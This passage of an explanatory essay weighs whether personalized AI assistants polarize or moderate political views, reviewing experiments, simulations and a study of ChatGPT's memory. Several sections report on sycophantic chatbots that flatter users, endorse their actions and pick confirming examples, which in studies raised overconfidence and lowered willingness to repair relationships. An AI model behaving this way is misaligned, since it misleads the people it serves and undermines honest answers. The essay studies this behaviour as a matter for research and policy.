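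Most of these tests concern advice and recommendations. Tan and colleagues describe a user who has complained about immigration and then gets mostly negative news about foreigners, but this is an illustration they did not test.

### Whether beliefs harden

The main experiments on beliefs involved agreeable chatbots without memory. They can show what flattery does to people, but not whether personalization causes it.

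The study most relevant to politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to a summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also thought themselves more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in this research. Attitudes changed only with models instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite, and only in some cases. Memory would therefore have to make an ordinary assistant considerably more agreeable before these results applied to it. In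 Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, a sycophantic chatbot drew people's choices closer together on average, which also counts against the claim that sycophancy reinforces beliefs.

Batista and Griffiths explain how an agreeable assistant could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone forms a hypothesis *h* from initial evidence *d*₀ and then receives a new example *d*₁ from an assistant. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of *h* is proportional to *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The first term is how well *h* predicts the new example, and the second is how probable *h* already was. If the examples are a fair sample of the world, repeated updates move the person towards the truth. If the assistant picks examples because they fit *h*, the person grows more confident in *h* whether or not it is true. The person's only mistake is to treat the examples as independent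 evidence, as in Nguyen's example of ten copies of one newspaper.

One experiment used a number puzzle to test whether chatbots reinforce people's beliefs. The 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, since it fits both the guess and the real rule. Only 5.9% of people who used the default GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Yet the default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to supply confirming examples. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to flatter them, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples probably did more harm than the flattery did. Still, this was a five-minute puzzle in which the chatbot was the only source of evidence, whereas people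 with political opinions also hear from family, colleagues and the news.

The evidence is stronger for personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility. The 2025 version of the paper describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those with a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the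 results. Its slant resembles perspective sycophancy, but it came from the researchers' design rather than from anything the chatbot had stored.

Jain and colleagues studied personalization, but not whether political mirroring changes people's beliefs over time. In April 2026, CJR reported that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the way chatbots present news and news sources. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, that sycophantic AI changed how participants approached their closest relationships, but they did not study political beliefs.

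## The case that assistants draw users together, and the dispute over the comparison

The lack of long-term evidence about political beliefs leaves room for the opposite prediction, that assistants will bring people's views closer together. The British philosopher Dan Williams made this case in March 2026 in an essay called *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He thinks social media moved influence from experts and editors to the general public, and that language models are moving some of it back. He calls them a "technocratising force", as quoted by Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

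### Back towards the experts

Williams thinks social media helped populism mainly by showing voters opinions that were already common but that established media had kept out, and by making it easier to organize around them, rather than by spreading fake news. Chatbots differ because the product AI companies promise is expert-level intelligence. Partisan or false answers make that product worse, expose the company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

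Williams also expects chatbots to persuade people human experts can't reach. According to the news site Hvylya, he argues that a chatbot can answer a person's particular question in detail, never tires of follow-ups, and doesn't talk down to anyone. Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 study, cited in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), in which believers in conspiracy theories lastingly revised their views after debating a chatbot. Still, Williams expects an effect only "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism.

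The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, makes a related argument about shared facts, comparing chatbots to American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three similar newscasts. His main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, Musk wrote that she had tried to run people over. Users asked Grok whether the video supported this, and its answer contradicted his claim. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which he expected because companies train their models on much the same text.

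One example is weak evidence, but Vox also describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that people made on X to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but only when the researchers used it through its developer interface, not on X.

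Matthews's argument depends on his assumption that few people give models much context. He says models behave much the same for everyone until users do. Memory weakens that assumption because it supplies context without any effort from the user. Matthews says his biggest doubt about his theory comes from sycophancy.

### A test with simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article that March, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested whether chatbots moderate people's views. The test used survey data on Americans' political opinions, and language models in place of human users. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data came from the Cooperative Election Study.

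The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch described the procedure in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch gave half of the simulated users beliefs drawn from the survey and the other half none. Each simulated user discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated the user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

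Burn-Murdoch found that, on average, every chatbot moved hardliners on both sides towards the middle. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them about as strongly towards the centre-left. He reports that hardliners still moved towards the middle when the chatbot had information about the user's political views.

If Rosen-Birch has described the weighting correctly, much of this result follows from the arithmetic. Let *x* be the user's opinion and *y* the chatbot's response, on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). The new opinion is 0.8*x* + 0.2*y*, so the user always moves a fifth of the way towards the response. Suppose two hardliners at −9 and 9 both get a response at −1. They end up at −7.4 and 7, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. Now suppose the chatbot panders to them, with responses at −6 and 6.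 They still move inwards, to −8.4 and 8.4. A hardliner can become more extreme only if the chatbot's response is more extreme than the hardliner's view. The formula also leaves out certainty, although in experiments with people, agreeable chatbots made some attitudes more extreme and more certain.

Rosen-Birch objected to the 20% weight in particular. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study of persuasion in the journal *Science*, but the models in that study were told to persuade people, and an ordinary assistant is not. Rosen-Birch also doubted that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person's, especially since models tend to agree. He was less fair in accusing Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, since Burn-Murdoch says his result held after he accounted for it.

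The remaining finding is that the chatbots' answers were on average more moderate than the hardliners' opinions, even when the chatbot had access to those opinions. That is evidence against a strong filter bubble in what people see, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs would change.

Experiments with real people suggest smaller effects. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' positions did not detectably change in any version, but their feelings towards the parties did. Talking to a chatbot that played a member of the other party but agreed with them reduced the gap between their warmth towards the two parties by about 11%, compared with talking to one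 that played a member of their own party who agreed with them. The difference had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. Short conversations with a chatbot playing a role are weak evidence about years of ordinary use, but these results don't support the assumption that people move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot tells them.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Britain in which people learned as much about political issues from chatbots as from a search engine. In follow-up trials, instructing the chatbot to be sycophantic or persuasive did not change the beliefs people formed. This is reassuring about misinformation, but if chatbots already moved people strongly toward expert opinion, one might have expected them to do better than search.

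### Moderate answers can still be narrow

An assistant could give everyone accurate, moderate answers and still leave out most of what is worth knowing about a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the breadth of language models' answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, racism and K-pop, wording each request in 200 ways. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

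Their measure is *D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of claims in each group. This converts entropy, the measure used in the memory experiments, into an effective number of different claims. A model that makes 100 different claims scores 100 if it makes them equally often, and less if it mostly repeats a few of them.

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison, saying that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information. The true gap may be larger than either figure, because Wright and colleagues' method tended to understate the diversity of search.

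Few people read 40 web pages to answer one question, and someone who opens only the top result may see fewer ideas than a chatbot would have offered. The study is more informative about a whole population than about one reader. If thousands of people ask about a topic in different words, they will collectively see fewer distinct claims from a chatbot than from those pages. This homogenization is the opposite of a personal bubble, which shows each person different information.

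Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, which is evidence against the fear that knowledge is steadily collapsing into a few standard answers. Letting models consult web pages also raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models, however, were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. On topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in the local language. Assistants that draw people towards a consensus may therefore be drawing them towards the one found in English-language sources.

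An assistant can give users the same information and still flatter each of them. Suppose the van owner from the earlier example and a neighbour who cycles to work both ask about the congestion charge. The assistant could give them the same four considerations, then tell each that their letter to the council is compelling. They would have the same information, but each would feel surer of being right.

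### Who pays for the answers

Brady and Finkel, two professors at Northwestern University, argued in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026) that the business model matters more than the technology. In their account, Facebook stopped showing posts in chronological order in 2009 because advertising required it to hold people's attention. Divisive posts held attention well, so polarization was an unintended by-product. They expect advertising to push chatbots to validate users in the same way, because people seldom return to a product that challenges them. They accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but point out that researchers had designed those chatbots to challenge users.

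OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of ChatGPT's free version in early 2026. Within six weeks it had more than 600 advertisers and annualized advertising revenue above $100 million. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers. Brady and Finkel consider this promise irrelevant, because a company can keep it and still design the assistant to prolong conversations.

The comparison's account of social media is more disputed than its proponents suggest. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020 did not detectably reduce polarization, although hostile posts on X did affect people's feelings about the other party. Outrage on social media also earns likes from an audience, which a private conversation with an assistant lacks.

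The main reply to Brady and Finkel is that AI companies' most important customers are businesses. Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that developers build first for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need accurate answers. Vox adds that it is hard to make a model biased for consumers without making it worse at paid work. But it warns that a company losing the competition for business customers might turn to flattery to keep consumers.

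This reply works better against false answers than against slanted ones, because every sentence in a slanted answer can be accurate. Personalization also avoids the technical difficulty that Vox describes. Memory doesn't change the model, so a law firm can use the same model without any consumer's notes.

Charging for subscriptions does not remove the temptation to please users either. CJR notes that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. Paying customers can enjoy validation as much as free users do. The adjustable political default that Sam Altman described would please customers with or without advertising. Letting users adjust the default also limits Matthews's argument, because a shared default brings people together only if they don't change it.

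### From the feed to the assistant

The relevance of the Facebook research to assistants depends on the stage at which the narrowing happens. The table matches each stage in the 2015 study with its nearest equivalent in an assistant, and also includes the form in which the information reaches the user.

| Stage | Facebook feed | Personalized assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Posts from friends, Pages and groups | Training data and retrieved web pages |
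| Tailoring | Ranking | Memory |
| User's choice | Clicking on a link | Phrasing a question |
| Result | A selection of existing items | A newly written answer |

The findings about the supply of information on social media hardly apply to assistants. Friends accounted for most of the narrowing among liberals on Facebook, but an assistant does not get its information from the user's friends. Everyone who uses the same model starts from the same training data, so they share any narrowness in it. Retrieval can reintroduce personal differences, since details the assistant remembers about a user may shape its web searches, but we can't estimate how much from the Facebook figures.

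Ranking and memory are more alike, because both use a person's past to decide what to put first. Researchers can therefore study memory the way they study feeds, by switching the personalization off and comparing the results, although the numbers from feed studies do not carry over. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) did this just before the 2026 midterm elections. Its *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same political questions to each person's ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer, with the memory setting hidden.

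Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This effect was small, like that of Facebook's ranking on cross-cutting news. It came from what the answers emphasized; their sources and tone did not change substantially. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, but they are the most direct evidence so far that an assistant's memory tailors political information to its user's side. CITP measured only the answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

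The evidence on clicking applies better to assistants, because selective exposure is a habit of people and not of any one platform. Conservatives on Facebook clicked less on opposing stories, and people probably keep that habit when they type a question. The chatbot experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that some of it affects how they word the question. But a Facebook user who ignores an opposing headline has still seen it, while someone who asks a slanted question may never learn what a neutral one would have produced. The size of the effect also depends on how the model responds to slanted wording, which studies of clicking can't measure.

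Research on feeds is least useful for understanding how assistants write new text. Facebook could show an article, hide it or move it down the page, so researchers could count cross-cutting articles. An assistant can combine ten sources in one paragraph and change the balance with an adjective or the order of two sentences. Readers also lose cues such as an outlet's familiar name, because an assistant presents material from any source in the same tone. Experiments on chatbot persuasion are a better guide here than feed research.

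These differences also matter for regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. For a feed, that version can show the newest posts first. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be answering with memory off, which should remove the small partisan shift that CITP measured. It would not remove the slant in a user's question, and CITP notes that models often still have access to a user's full name and approximate location. An assistant also has no equivalent of chronological order. Even without information about the user, its answer has to put some consideration first, and its training largely determines which one.
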